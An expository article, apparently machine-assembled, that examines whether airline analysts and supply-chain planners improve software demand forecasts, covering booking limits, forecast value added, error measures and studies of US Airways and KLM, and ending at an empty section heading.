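# Do People Improve Automated Demand Forecasts? Evidence from Airlines, Hotels and Supply Chains

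## How automated demand forecasts are made and where people change them

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of a product customers will want over some future period, such as seats on a flight, rooms on a night or boxes of cereal in a month. Airlines, hotels, manufacturers and retailers need far more of these estimates than their staff could produce by hand, so software makes the first version. According to *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005), a large airline has thousands of flights a day, hundreds of thousands of origin-destination pairs and dozens of prices for each pair, all repeated for hundreds of days into the future.

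The system forecast is the number that the software produces. In many firms, an employee reviews it, and may change it, before the firm acts on it. This employee is called an analyst in airlines and hotels and a planner in manufacturing and retail. The change is called an adjustment, or override, and the result is the adjusted forecast. People also use "override" for a change to the decision that software computes from the forecast, such as the number of cheap tickets on sale. The difference matters because a firm can allow one kind of change and forbid the other.

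### One flight through an airline's system

Airlines built the first large systems of this kind after the United States loosened its control of fares in 1978. New low-cost carriers undercut the established ones, and American Airlines responded by selling a limited number of discount tickets on each flight. Its software for setting those numbers went into full use in January 1985. The practice is now called revenue management, which means selling a fixed stock of seats or rooms to the mix of customers that brings in the most money. Van Ryzin and Talluri put the gain at about 4% to 5% of revenue, roughly what many airlines earn in total profit in a good year.

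An airline's forecast starts with records of earlier departures, which show how many tickets the airline sold in each fare class (a price level with its own conditions, such as advance purchase), how many passengers cancelled or failed to turn up, and which classes were on sale at the time. A closed class records no sales however many people wanted a ticket, so the software first estimates this missing, or censored, demand. Lecture slides from MIT show the rest as a loop. Past bookings feed the forecasting models, the forecasts feed an optimizer, and the optimizer sends booking limits to the reservation system. The bookings that system accepts are added to the records for the next round.

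Tom Bacon, in *Why demand forecasting is a bit like ‘tracking the storm’*, gives an example of such a forecast for flight 102, leaving at 6 pm on 4 March 2015. It predicts 72 passengers at $50 to $100, 34 at $101 to $120, 21 at $121 to $150, and so on up to two at more than $275. An airline may make a crude first version 360 days before departure, which the software then revises as bookings come in, perhaps every day. Bacon, who has worked in airlines for 25 years, concedes that the precision seems ridiculous, but the airline needs some estimate of how many passengers will book late at high fares in order to know when to stop selling cheap seats. Monthly or quarterly forecasts are too coarse for this, as *Dual-Temporal LSTM with Hybrid Attention for Airline Passenger Load Factor Forecasting* (2026) also notes.

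The optimizer turns the forecast into a rule for accepting or refusing bookings. It compares the fare on offer now with the revenue the airline can expect to lose later by giving up the seat. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will book the seat next week for $100. Holding the seat is worth $60 on average, so the airline should accept a $75 fare today and refuse a $50 one.

In many airlines the rule takes the form of booking limits. A booking limit is the maximum number of seats the firm will sell at a given fare. van Ryzin and Talluri work through a case with 30 seats and three classes:

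| Fare | Seats protected for this fare and higher ones | Booking limit for this fare and lower ones |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12 | 30 |
| $75 | 22 | 18 |
| $50 | 30 | 8 |

The limit for a class is the capacity minus the seats the airline protects for the classes above it, so it is 30 − 12 = 18 for the $75 class and 30 − 22 = 8 for the $50 class. The more expensive classes can still book any seats the cheaper ones leave unsold. An airline can express the same policy as a bid price, a minimum fare that rises as seats run out. Here the bid price is below $50 while more than 22 seats remain and above $75 once 12 or fewer remain. Hotels can apply the same arithmetic to the rooms for one night.

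An adjustment to the forecast therefore changes which tickets a customer can buy. For example, if an analyst expects three more $100 passengers than the system forecast, the optimizer might protect 15 seats for that fare instead of 12, which lowers the combined limit on the two cheaper classes from 18 to 15. If the three extra passengers appear, the airline collects $100 instead of $75 for each of three seats, a gain of $75. If they don't, three seats that $75 customers would have bought fly empty, and the airline loses $225. The analyst would have to be right more than three times in four for the change to raise revenue on average.

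After the flight departs, its bookings are added to the historical data. Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* that if nobody corrects for an unusual event, the airline can allocate seats using a wrong forecast, and the unusual bookings can then distort the data behind later forecasts.

### One product through a manufacturer's or retailer's system

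An airline treats its seats as fixed and uses the forecast to decide whom to sell them to, while a manufacturer or retailer uses it to decide how much to make or buy. Manufacturers and retailers forecast demand by SKU, or stock keeping unit, which is one distinct product as the firm counts it. The 400-gram box of a cereal is one SKU and the 750-gram box is another.

Software estimates each SKU's usual sales level and any trend or seasonal swing from its sales history, then projects them forward. When sales only vary around a steady level, the best forecast for every future month is the long-run average. The forecast then goes to a meeting, commonly part of sales and operations planning, where departments such as sales, marketing and operations agree on one set of figures. According to the textbook chapter *Human judgment*, most companies start from the statistical forecast and often adjust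 it to whatever the people involved agree on. They do not all want the same number, since a firm may pay its sales staff for sales and its operations staff for saving money.

Suppose the system forecasts demand of 1,000 boxes for May. The sales manager reports that a supermarket chain will feature the cereal that month, and the managers at the meeting raise the forecast to 1,400. The firm has 300 boxes in stock and wants 200 in reserve, so it orders 1,400 + 200 − 300 = 1,300 boxes instead of 900. If the chain drops the promotion, the firm ends the month with 400 more boxes than it wanted. If the promotion runs but nobody has told the planner, the firm orders only 900 and has 1,200 boxes to meet demand for 1,400. At a steady rate of sale, it runs out in the last week of May.

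Planners usually get fewer chances to correct themselves than airline analysts. A flight's forecast can change daily for most of a year, whereas an order that has gone to the factory is hard to cancel. Planners also document their changes less thoroughly. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a paper about software that revises forecasts, notes that manual changes can go unrecorded. A firm that keeps only the adjusted forecast cannot find out later whether the adjustment helped.

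### Where people can step in

The most detailed account of what airline analysts change comes from a field study, published in 2020, of an established airline that was replacing its revenue management software. The airline had practised revenue management for more than 25 years, and its system controls ticket offers for more than 6,000 departures a day. One researcher worked there as an analyst for three months, then spent over a year in the IT department preparing the switch. The team also read internal manuals and interviewed four analysts with 2 to 16 years of experience. Although the number of interviews is small, the study is good evidence of what analysts can do. It does not show whether their changes improve forecast accuracy or revenue, because the researchers measured neither.

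What they can do is change nearly everything. Take a trade fair that will fill flights to one city for a week in March.

- **Past data.** After the fair, an analyst can exclude that week's sales so that they do not inflate later forecasts. Analysts do the same for weeks that strikes or bad weather disrupted. On a new route with no history, they choose a similar route whose sales the software uses in the meantime.
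- **Events.** Before the fair, an analyst can mark its dates in the system, and can also enter a higher level of demand for them.
- **The forecast.** Analysts can change the seasonal pattern or the baseline itself. A baseline change lasts, so it suits something like a competitor's entry into the market better than it suits a one-week fair.
- **The optimizer's output.** Analysts can raise or lower the bid price, set a floor or ceiling for it, change overbooking limits, or simply close a fare class by hand.

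A planner can make roughly equivalent changes at each point, by removing an unusual month from the history, flagging a promotion, changing the forecast in the meeting, or changing the order.

Because analysts can override several steps, two people can correct for the same fair. Under the airline's old arrangement, one department adjusted forecasts and another adjusted bid prices and availability, without seeing the forecasts in detail. If both allowed for the fair, the airline would protect too many seats. The second department also acted last, so it could cancel a sound adjustment without knowing that anyone had made it. Under the new arrangement, one group was responsible for markets and prices and another for individual flights, but the airline kept the same number of analysts and still let them override every step. Some experts expected the better software to reduce the number of adjustments.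 The researchers doubted this but had no figures to test it.

The forecasting analysts interviewed also said it was hard to judge whether a forecast was right, and almost impossible to follow up the effect of a change because they could not know what would have happened without it.

This airline does not seem unusual. Industry systems generally let analysts change model settings, forecasts and offers, according to *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* (2022), which draws on talks with revenue management departments and software suppliers. Rennie and colleagues similarly found that airline and railway analysts inspect bookings by eye and use intuition to decide whether to make adjustments. Van Ryzin and Talluri describe a clearer division of labour, in which software handles routine decisions and alerts an analyst when conditions are extraordinary.

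Analysts have so far kept a role alongside newer pricing tools. Delta (2025) told US senators that its AI tool forecasts demand and recommends prices, while analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". The Points Guy reported that the tool covered about 3% of the airline's domestic routes in July 2025 and that Delta hoped to reach about 20% by the end of that year. *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026) describes Delta's longer-term aim of merging fare setting and availability control into one price for each request. This would probably leave analysts fewer places to intervene.

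### Outside information and noise

The case for adjusting forecasts is that people may have outside information, meaning relevant facts that the forecasting system lacks. Software that learns from past bookings cannot allow for a trade fair that the organisers announced yesterday. Bacon explains that an airline's system, by default, largely ignores a sudden jump in bookings unless it persists. An analyst who knows why bookings jumped can set the system to react faster, and three to five strong observations may then change the forecast completely. Salespeople also have softer knowledge that is hard to enter as data, such as how confident a customer sounds about the coming year. *Human judgment* adds that people may be better than models at picking out which combinations of causes matter. Ten possible causes make 45 pairs and 120 triples, more than a model can easily estimate from a short sales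 history. The case is weaker for facts that a firm could give to the software, such as a promotion's discount, length and advertising budget. Good statistical models of promotions exist.

The case against adjustment is that people see patterns in noise, the random variation that holds no information about the future. If a product's monthly sales vary at random around a steady level, the chance that the last three months show steady growth is one in six, because three different numbers can fall in six orders and only one rises throughout. A planner with 600 such products will find about 100 that seem to be growing, and will make their forecasts worse by raising them. According to *Human judgment*, people also tend to add variation to a flat forecast so that it resembles past sales, which can badly hurt accuracy. Small numbers probably make this worse. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting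 of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) deals with airline routes where most of the recorded counts are zero, and on such a route two bookings in a week can look like a rise in demand when they may mean nothing. Even van Ryzin and Talluri, who want analysts to oversee the software, think most people are not good at weighing uncertain demand, whatever their experience.

Both arguments can be right about the same planner, who may know of one real promotion and also see several trends that don't exist. A firm has to find out whether adjustments for real promotions improve its forecasts more than adjustments for imagined trends harm them, and whether it can tell the two apart before it places an order.

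## How to measure whether an adjustment improved a forecast

To measure whether an adjustment improved a forecast, a firm has to keep the forecast it would have used if nobody had stepped in. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, lists the system forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales as the data to store for each item in each week. The firm should also store the date of each change and the planner's reason for it, written before anyone knows the outcome. When the sales figures arrive, the firm calculates the error of both forecasts for the same item and week and compares them.

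The software's forecast and the planner's adjusted forecast should be based on data up to the same date. If the software makes its forecast on the 1st of the month and the planner changes it on the 15th, the planner has seen two more weeks of orders, and some of any improvement may come from the newer data. A fair comparison uses the forecast the software would have made on the 15th. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, propose a design for forecasting medicine sales that stores both when an event happened and when the forecasters learned of it. They have not tested whether the design improves forecasts, but storing both dates lets an evaluator exclude a promotion the firm agreed in May when judging a forecast made in April.

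Forecasts predict demand, but firms record sales, which understate demand when stock runs out. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 boxes, a planner cuts this to 800, and the firm stocks 800. Customers want 1,000 and buy all 800. Judged by sales, the planner was exactly right and the software was 200 too high, when in fact the software was exactly right and the planner was 200 too low. Kazemzadeh and Naderi mark such periods as censored and do not estimate the lost sales. But leaving out the censored periods removes some upward adjustments that would have looked good, because demand tended to be high in those periods. A firm can estimate the missing demand, as airlines do, and check whether the conclusion changes when it leaves those periods out.

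### Error, bias and value added

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, define the error as actual demand minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The absolute error is the size of the error, ignoring its sign. The percentage error is the absolute error divided by actual demand. The squared error is the error multiplied by itself, so one error of 20 units counts as much as four errors of 10. Bias is the average of the signed errors. A forecast that is 50 units too low one month and 50 too high the next has an average absolute error of 50 and no bias.

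Forecast value added is the error of the system forecast minus the error of the adjusted forecast, so it is positive if the adjustment helped. Firms can calculate it with any of these measures and for any step in the process. Gilliland also compares forecasts with a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. Suppose the naive forecast has an average error of 50%, the software's forecast 40% and the adjusted forecast 42%. The software reduced the error by 10 percentage points, and people's adjustments increased it by 2.

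Average results can hide large differences between products. When the consumer goods maker Newell Rubbermaid did this analysis, the software's forecasts were on average 5 points better than the naive forecast, and manual changes made them 2 points worse. For many items, though, the software did considerably worse than the naive forecast. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies in one framework and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of SKUs. A firm should therefore look at value added by product group and by planner before drawing conclusions about adjustments in general.

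### Why percentage error misleads for slow sellers

Percentage error is the most popular measure in practice, but it works poorly for slow-selling products. If the software forecasts 6 bottles of a shampoo and customers buy 2, the error is 4 bottles, or 200%. An error of 100 units on a product that sells 1,000 is only 10%. The average of the two is 105%, which mostly reflects the error on the shampoo. Percentage error is also undefined when sales are zero, as they were for 271 of the 6,882 monthly forecasts that Davydenko and Fildes collected from a European maker of household and personal care products.

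Average percentage error also favours low forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example in which demand is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest average absolute error, 10 units. A forecast of 22 misses by 11.6 units on average, but its average percentage error is 38%, compared with 44% for the forecast of 30.

An upward adjustment does the most harm when demand turns out low, and percentage error magnifies that harm because it divides the miss by the low demand. Suppose the software forecasts 100 in each of two months and the planner raises both forecasts to 150. Demand is 150 in the first month and 50 in the second. The adjustment cuts the first month's error from 50 to 0 and raises the second month's from 50 to 100, so the average absolute error is unchanged, but the average percentage error rises from 67% to 100%.

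In the data of Davydenko and Fildes, planners changed 69% of the forecasts (4,779) and raised 3,394 of those. The average percentage error of the changed forecasts rose from 47.9% to 56.9%, but the median, the value with half the cases on either side, fell from 25% to 20%. Neither measure alone shows whether the adjustments helped, because a few very low sales figures can dominate the average, and the median stays the same however bad the worst misses become.

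Their own measure never divides by demand. For each SKU, they take the mean absolute error of the adjusted forecasts and divide it by the mean absolute error of the system forecasts for the same months. A ratio of 0.8 means that adjustments cut the error on that SKU by a fifth. They then combine the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies numbers together and takes a root. The reason is that an ordinary average treats ratios unfairly. If a planner halves the error on one product and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests that the planner made things 25% worse, while their geometric mean is 1. With r for the ratio of each SKU, n for its number of forecasts and m for the number of SKUs, the full formula is:

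(r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

If the product whose error halved had 24 forecasts and the one whose error doubled had 12, the result would be 0.79, an average improvement of 21%. On the real data the result was 0.90, so by this measure the planners cut the error by 10%.

This ratio is a better guide than percentage error, but it is unreliable for a SKU with fewer than about five forecasts. It also weights SKUs by how many forecasts they have, not by how much they sell. Suppose a planner halves the error on a product selling 10 units a month and doubles it on one selling 10,000. If both products have the same number of forecasts, the planner scores exactly 1, the same as making no adjustments, although the firm is much worse off. So a firm should also add up the errors in units or in money.

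Another weakness of measures based on absolute error is that they often rate zero as the most accurate forecast for products that sell only occasionally. Joannes Vermorel, who runs the supply chain software firm Lokad, raised this problem in a debate that Lokad hosted in January 2025. For example, a product might sell nothing in six weeks out of ten and 5 units in each of the other four. A forecast of 2, the true average, has an average absolute error of 2.4, while a forecast of zero has an error of only 2. A planner who cut the forecast from 2 to zero would get credit for an improvement, even though the shop would have nothing to sell. Squared error correctly favors the forecast of 2, with an average of 6 against 10 for zero, and measuring bias shows that the zero forecast is 2 units too low on average.

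### When a change reduces the error

An adjustment improves a forecast if it moves the forecast in the right direction and does not overshoot actual demand by as much as the system forecast missed it. Let e be actual demand minus the system forecast, and let a be the adjustment. The adjusted forecast has an error of e − a, so the adjustment helps if |e − a| < |e|. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives a² < 2ae, which holds only if a has the same sign as e and is less than twice its size.

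Suppose the system forecast is 100 and demand turns out to be 120. The system's error, e, is then 20, and any increase of less than 40 makes the forecast more accurate.

| Adjustment | Adjusted forecast | Absolute error | Absolute error saved | Squared error saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | – | – |
| +10 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| +30 | 130 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| +45 | 145 | 25 | −5 | −225 |
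| −5 | 95 | 25 | −5 | −225 |

The planner who added 45 was right that demand would be higher than the forecast, but made the forecast worse by the same amount as the planner who cut it by 5.

The squared error saved in each case is 2ae − a². Over many cases, the average saving is positive only if twice the average of a × e exceeds the average of a², or:

average of (a × e) ÷ average of a² > ½

If the four rows of the table were four different products, the ratio would be 400 ÷ 762.5, or 0.52, which just passes. A ratio of 0.8 means that for every 100 units planners add, demand exceeds the system forecast by about 80. A ratio of 1 means that the changes are about the right size. Between ½ and 1, they are too large but still help. Between 0 and ½, they tend to go in the right direction but are so large that they do harm, so scaling them down could make them helpful. A ratio of zero or less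 means that the changes hold no useful information. *Human judgment* describes a related correction by the economist Henri Theil, in which a firm fits a line to past forecasts and past demand and uses it to correct new forecasts.

The one-half condition applies only to squared error, which can rise even when absolute error falls. For example, a planner might add 10 to each of three forecasts that were 10 too low, and add 20 to a fourth that was exactly right. Three of the four changes help, and total absolute error falls from 30 to 20. But total squared error rises from 300 to 400, and the ratio is 0.43. Whether the changes were worth making depends on whether one large miss costs the firm more than several small ones.

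An adjustment also can't change the absolute error by more than its own size, so moving a forecast from 1,000 to 1,010 reduces the error by at most 10 units. A planner who makes 600 such changes a month, at three minutes each, spends 30 hours to reduce each error by at most 1% of the forecast. For this reason, Vandeput (2021), in *Vandeput's Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting (book excerpt)*, advises firms to track how long each team spends on the forecast as well as the value it adds. Baker (2021), in *Maximizing Forecast Value Added through Machine Learning and "Nudges"*, proposes a minimum value added that separates beneficial changes from damaging ones. Squared error can make small changes look more valuable than they are. Where the software misses by 100, a one-unit change in the right direction reduces the squared error by 199.

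### People choose which forecasts to change

Comparing the forecasts that people changed with the ones they left alone is misleading, because people choose which forecasts to change. Suppose planners adjust only promoted products, where the system forecast misses by 50 units on average, and reduce the average miss to 35. On the products they leave alone, the system misses by 10 on average. The adjusted forecasts then have more than three times the error of the unadjusted ones, even though the adjustments reduced the error by 15 units on average. If planners mostly changed easy forecasts instead, the same comparison could make harmful changes look good.

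In Davydenko and Fildes's data, the system forecasts that planners later raised had an average error of 39% before adjustment, while those they later lowered had an average error of 70%. Much of that gap probably comes from months with very low sales, since the medians were close (25% and 24%), but it would still distort any comparison that didn't account for it.

Comparing one month's forecast error with the next has a similar flaw. Fildes and colleagues found that the previous forecast's error influences whether people adjust (quoted in Doherty 2024, *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*). An unusually large error is often followed by a smaller one even if nobody adjusts the forecast, so a planner who adjusts after bad months will seem to have improved it.

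Comparing the two forecasts for the same case removes these problems, but it describes only the cases that people picked. Planners who improved the 200 forecasts they adjusted out of 1,000 might not have improved the other 800. The comparison also misses improvements that planners made earlier in the process. If a planner removes the effect of a strike from the sales history, the system forecast gets better, but the improvement counts as the software's. To measure the overall effect of letting planners intervene, a firm would need a field experiment that assigns some cases to human discretion and others to the software alone.

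Credit is also hard to divide between teams. Vandeput's method compares each team's forecast with that of the team before it. Suppose the system forecast is 1,000, and sales and marketing each unknowingly add 300 for the same promotion. If demand is 1,300, the first team to adjust removes the whole error and the second adds an error of the same size. Both teams had the same good information, but which one gets the credit depends on who went first.

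### The case against forecast value added

Doherty thinks firms should not track value added, except once to show overconfident teams how bad their changes are. He is head of communication at Lokad, which sells software that automates supply chain decisions, so his employer stands to gain if firms give up manual changes. Some supporters of tracking value added have commercial interests too. Gilliland was marketing SAS's forecasting software when he wrote his 2013 article, and Baker runs a supply chain consultancy. The forecasting journal Foresight published five commentaries with Doherty's article, including de Kok's *Using FVA the Right Way* (2024) and Sologubova's *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable* (2024). Baker wrote another, and defended the method against Vermorel in the 2025 debate.

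Doherty's main argument is that an adjustment can improve a forecast even if the reason for it was wrong. For example, a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales rise. The manager gets the credit, but sales may have risen for some other reason. Doherty concludes that there is no such thing as positive or negative value, "only lucky/unlucky tweaks".

An adjustment can improve a single month's forecast by luck, but random adjustments make forecasts worse on average. Adjustments reduce the average squared error only if the average of a × e is more than half the average of a², where a is the adjustment and e is actual demand minus the software's forecast. If the software is unbiased and the adjustments are unrelated to its errors, the average of a × e is close to zero, and the average squared error rises by about the average of a². A lasting improvement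 over thousands of cases is therefore good evidence that people knew something the software missed.

A firm needs more than a few cases to tell whether its adjustments help. A planner whose changes are equally likely to help or hurt has a 19% chance of improving at least eight forecasts out of twelve. In Davydenko and Fildes's data, 2,730 of the 4,779 changes, or 57%, improved the forecast, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 59%. That interval assumes the cases are independent, but one cancelled promotion can spoil the forecasts for many products at once, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

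An adjustment can score well without adding outside information. If the software's forecasts are always about 50 units too low, a planner can improve them by adding 50 to each, but so could a simple automatic correction. A firm can check for this by comparing the adjusted forecast with the system forecast plus its average past error. It can also use the recorded reasons for adjustments. Because causes are hard to establish, Baker has planners state their assumptions and tests these against events the next month. For example, if a planner expected a supermarket to run a promotion, the firm can check whether it did. The firm can then calculate value added separately for promotions, lost customers and hunches. This won't prove what caused the sales, but a manager can decide which changes to allow without that proof.

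Doherty also argues that software has become good enough to make the exercise pointless. In the M5 competition to forecast Walmart sales, the 50 best methods all used machine learning. But the contest compared forecasting methods with one another, so it can't show that a planner with news the data lacked would have made the forecasts worse. Baker pointed out that 92% of the entrants lost to exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives recent sales more weight than older ones. That is a reason to compare the system forecast with a simple benchmark too.

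His point about uncertainty is stronger. Most firms use value added to compare single-number forecasts, but a firm deciding how much stock to hold needs to know how likely each level of demand is. Baker replied that de Kok has devised a version for probability forecasts, called stochastic value added. Vermorel doubted that anyone in sales or marketing would edit a probability distribution by hand, and he is probably right. De Kok had already proposed changes to the formula, the choice of error measure and the grouping of products in *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (2023). Doherty adds that a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, which no measure of forecast error can detect.

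He also warns that people will game the measure. A department may change forecasts just to look useful, but pointless changes usually lower its score, so counting every change discourages them. Gilliland reports, without giving figures, that salespeople at the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic made fewer frivolous changes once their manager stopped requiring them to adjust every forecast and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner". The danger is worse when the people who adjust a forecast can also affect the outcome, for example by holding back orders until next month so that sales match their number. Tying bonuses to value added would make that more likely.

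Doherty takes an example of waste from a book by Gilliland, in which the forecast agreed at a meeting was less accurate than the one it replaced for 11 weeks out of 13. Gilliland wants managers to find out why before they decide whether to abolish the meeting, while Doherty would abolish it at once. The managers know that the meeting does harm only because somebody kept both forecasts. A single check isn't enough, because its result goes out of date when the firm replaces its software or its planners.

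## What studies of airline and hotel analysts found

An airline that stores both the system's forecast and the analyst's cannot judge them just by comparing them with its bookings, because the forecast it used affected which tickets it sold. In the earlier example of a flight with 30 seats, the system forecasts 12 passengers at $100 and an analyst raises the number to 15. In this example, 18 people want a $75 ticket and book early, and 12 others want a $100 ticket and book late. The last three of the early group would pay $100 if the $75 tickets had sold out.

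If the airline uses the system forecast, it protects 12 seats and sells 18 tickets at $75 and 12 at $100, so that forecast is exactly right. If it uses the adjusted forecast, it protects 15 seats and closes the $75 class after 15 sales. The next three customers pay $100, and the late group brings the total at that fare to 15, so the adjusted forecast is exactly right. Whichever forecast the airline uses looks perfect, and the other looks wrong by three passengers.

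The three customers who paid more illustrate the problem. *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems* (Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar, 2020) points out that someone who finds a class closed may buy a different ticket or none at all. Closing a class can therefore lower its booking count and raise another's, and the booking records don't show which customers switched.

Cleophas (2009), in *Simulation-Based Analysis of Forecast Performance Evaluations for Airline Revenue Management*, warns of self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind and finds no clean way to avoid them using an airline's own records. The airline can estimate the demand hidden by closed fare classes and judge the forecast against that estimate, but the estimating method is itself part of the forecasting system. It can also reduce the forecast to the bookings that the limits would have allowed, but those limits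 came from the forecast. Customer surveys have their own biases, and click records cover only online sales. Cleophas, who wrote the thesis in cooperation with Lufthansa, therefore used simulated flights, for which the researcher knows the true demand. Simulation can show what a forecasting error costs, but not whether real analysts make smaller errors than the software, because a simulated analyst has only the information the researcher supplies.

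Some airlines lacked the records to compare analysts' forecasts with the system's, even imperfectly. According to Bacon, in *How to forecast more accurately*, an analyst's forecast often replaces the original, which the system does not save. When an analyst changes the number of seats on sale directly, the system stores a forecast that nobody acted on. Bacon does not say how many airlines have this problem, but gaps in the records also hampered studies of KLM and a large US carrier.

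Bacon suggests judging each forecast error by its effect on the flight. An airline that forecasts too many high-fare passengers flies with empty seats, called spoilage. If it forecasts too few, it fills the plane with cheap tickets and turns away people who would have paid more, called spill. A forecast that was 5% too high may have caused neither if it never led the airline to close a fare class. Bacon also suggests checking accuracy at fixed times, such as 60 days before departure, and checking expensive fares later because few people book them that early.

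### An error measure that allows for closed fares

Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman (2019), in *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?*, propose a measure that deals with part of the problem by comparing the forecast with past bookings made while the same fare classes were open. For the flight above, the forecast would need one number for $100 bookings while the $75 class is open and another for $100 bookings after it closes. The airline would then test each number only against periods when the same fares were on sale.

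For example, the system and the analyst might both forecast one $100 booking a week while the cheaper class is open. Once it closes, the system forecasts three a week and the analyst forecasts four. If bookings in the weeks after closure average 3.8, the analyst was closer. Comparing the forecasts only on bookings after closure is fairer than counting all $100 bookings, because the result doesn't depend on how much earlier the analyst's change made the class close.

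Fiig and his co-authors prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that the forecast with the smallest conditional error also earns the most revenue, regardless of the fare structure or how customers choose between fares. Earlier research had not settled whether better forecasts earn an airline more money. Rennie and colleagues note in their review that, under one common method of setting booking limits, forecasting too high or too low can even increase revenue.

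Fiig and colleagues simulated a single flight and a network of several competing airlines. They introduced errors into the forecast's price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand falls as the price rises. A 10% error reduced revenue by up to about 1%, and a 20% error reduced it by up to 4%. Doubling the error roughly quadrupled the worst loss, so an analyst can save more revenue by correcting one large error than by correcting many small ones. A 4% loss is close to the whole gain that van Ryzin and Talluri attribute to revenue management.

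An airline can't use this measure to test a forecast for fares it never offered. If an analyst always closes the $75 class early on Friday flights, no bookings exist to show how well that class would have sold later. The simulations deal with errors in a forecasting model, so they estimate what accuracy is worth but don't test whether analysts improve it.

### What analysts add to airline revenue

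Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville (2007) presented a method for measuring how adjusted and unadjusted passenger forecasts perform. Rennie and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an airline can earn significantly more if its analysts can reliably improve the forecasts on critical flights. Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, lists the paper among several airline studies that show human judgment to be valuable. The condition in Rennie and colleagues' summary is a reason to read the result more cautiously, since it puts a value on good adjustments without showing that analysts make them.

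The most direct test took place at US Airways. *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (Zeni, 2003) describes an experiment that separated the effect of the analysts from that of the software. It concluded that analysts' interaction with the system increases revenue by up to 3%. Because the experiment measured revenue, Zeni did not have to estimate what demand would have been in each fare class, which avoided the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts.

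Rennie and colleagues later described the figure differently, reporting that analysts accounted for around 3% of the *additional* revenue earned during the study. On flights that bring in $100 million, 3% more revenue is $3 million. If revenue management adds $5 million to those flights, 3% of the addition is only $150,000. The original study's abstract supports the reading of 3% more revenue, though "up to" makes 3% a maximum rather than an average.

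Zeni's figure covers everything the analysts did, so it does not show that their forecasts were better. Koupriouchina cites an estimate that cutting forecast error by a fifth could raise revenue by 1%. If that relationship were linear, analysts would have to cut the error by about 60% to gain 3% through accuracy alone. It seems more likely that much of the gain came from other interventions, such as changing booking limits by hand on a flight that was filling too fast. The result is also more than twenty years old, and the software used for comparison was probably weaker than what airlines use now. It is good evidence that analysts can raise revenue, but poor evidence about which of their adjustments to allow.

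### KLM's revenue forecasts

Franses (2010), in *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts*, examined monthly revenue at KLM Royal Dutch Airlines from April 2004 to December 2008. KLM's experts had forecast revenue one, two and three months ahead for seven world regions and the whole airline. The experts had seen a statistical model's forecasts, but Franses did not have these and could not tell how much the experts had relied on them.

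He built a substitute. For each horizon he fitted a regression that predicted the experts' forecast from the time of year, the dollar–euro exchange rate, US industrial production, the oil price and US unemployment. It explained 86% to 90% of the variation in the experts' forecasts. Franses treated the fitted value as the part of the forecast that any outsider could reproduce, and the remainder as the experts' intuition. He then compared both the full forecast and the reproducible part with actual revenue:

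| Forecast horizon | Error of KLM's experts | Error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| 2 months | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| 1 month | 6.7 | 13.9 |

Each figure is a root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. Monthly revenue ran from roughly 240 to 440 in the same units, so the experts were typically off by about 2% one month ahead. Their error was less than half that of the reconstruction.

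The reconstruction imitates the experts using a handful of economic figures that were at least two months old, without any bookings data, so this is not a test of people overriding a system. An airline has already sold many of its tickets a month before the period being forecast, which probably explains why the experts' error fell by 30% between the three-month and one-month forecasts while the reconstruction's error did not fall. KLM's real model could presumably use bookings too, so some of what Franses calls intuition may be information that the experts took from the software.

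Franses also tested the forecasts for bias by fitting a line relating actual revenue to forecast revenue, both in logarithms. If the forecasts are unbiased, the line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Of the 21 combinations of region and horizon, 11 failed this test. The forecasts for Europe and for Middle and South America passed at every horizon, and those for the Middle East and India failed at every one. The slope for the Middle East three months ahead was 0.69, so where the experts' forecast was 10% higher, revenue was only about 7% higher. The experts expected larger swings than occurred. A firm could correct for this by shrinking the forecasts toward their usual level, much like Theil's correction from the previous section.

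Franses concludes that KLM's experts tended to forecast too high, because their largest misses were mostly overestimates, typically in 2008, when revenue was falling everywhere. But the average errors for the airline as a whole were small. Forecasts were about 0.35 units too high three months ahead and 0.42 units too low one month ahead, or roughly a tenth of 1% of revenue. The experts' overestimates came more from missing the downturn than from forecasting too high in ordinary months.

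Franses also found no bias in the reconstruction and inferred that intuition caused the bias in the experts' forecasts. That inference is weak because, three months ahead, the two slopes were almost equally far from 1, at 0.955 for the reconstruction and 0.942 for the experts. The reconstruction passed the test for bias mainly because its slope was less precisely estimated, with a standard error of 0.068 against 0.028 for the experts.

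In *Improving judgmental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, a later survey that reuses the KLM data, Franses reaches a less favorable conclusion. In research where the model's forecasts were available, managers make frequent and large changes to them. These changes can improve accuracy in specific cases, but generally not by much.

### Analysts who forecast too high on purpose

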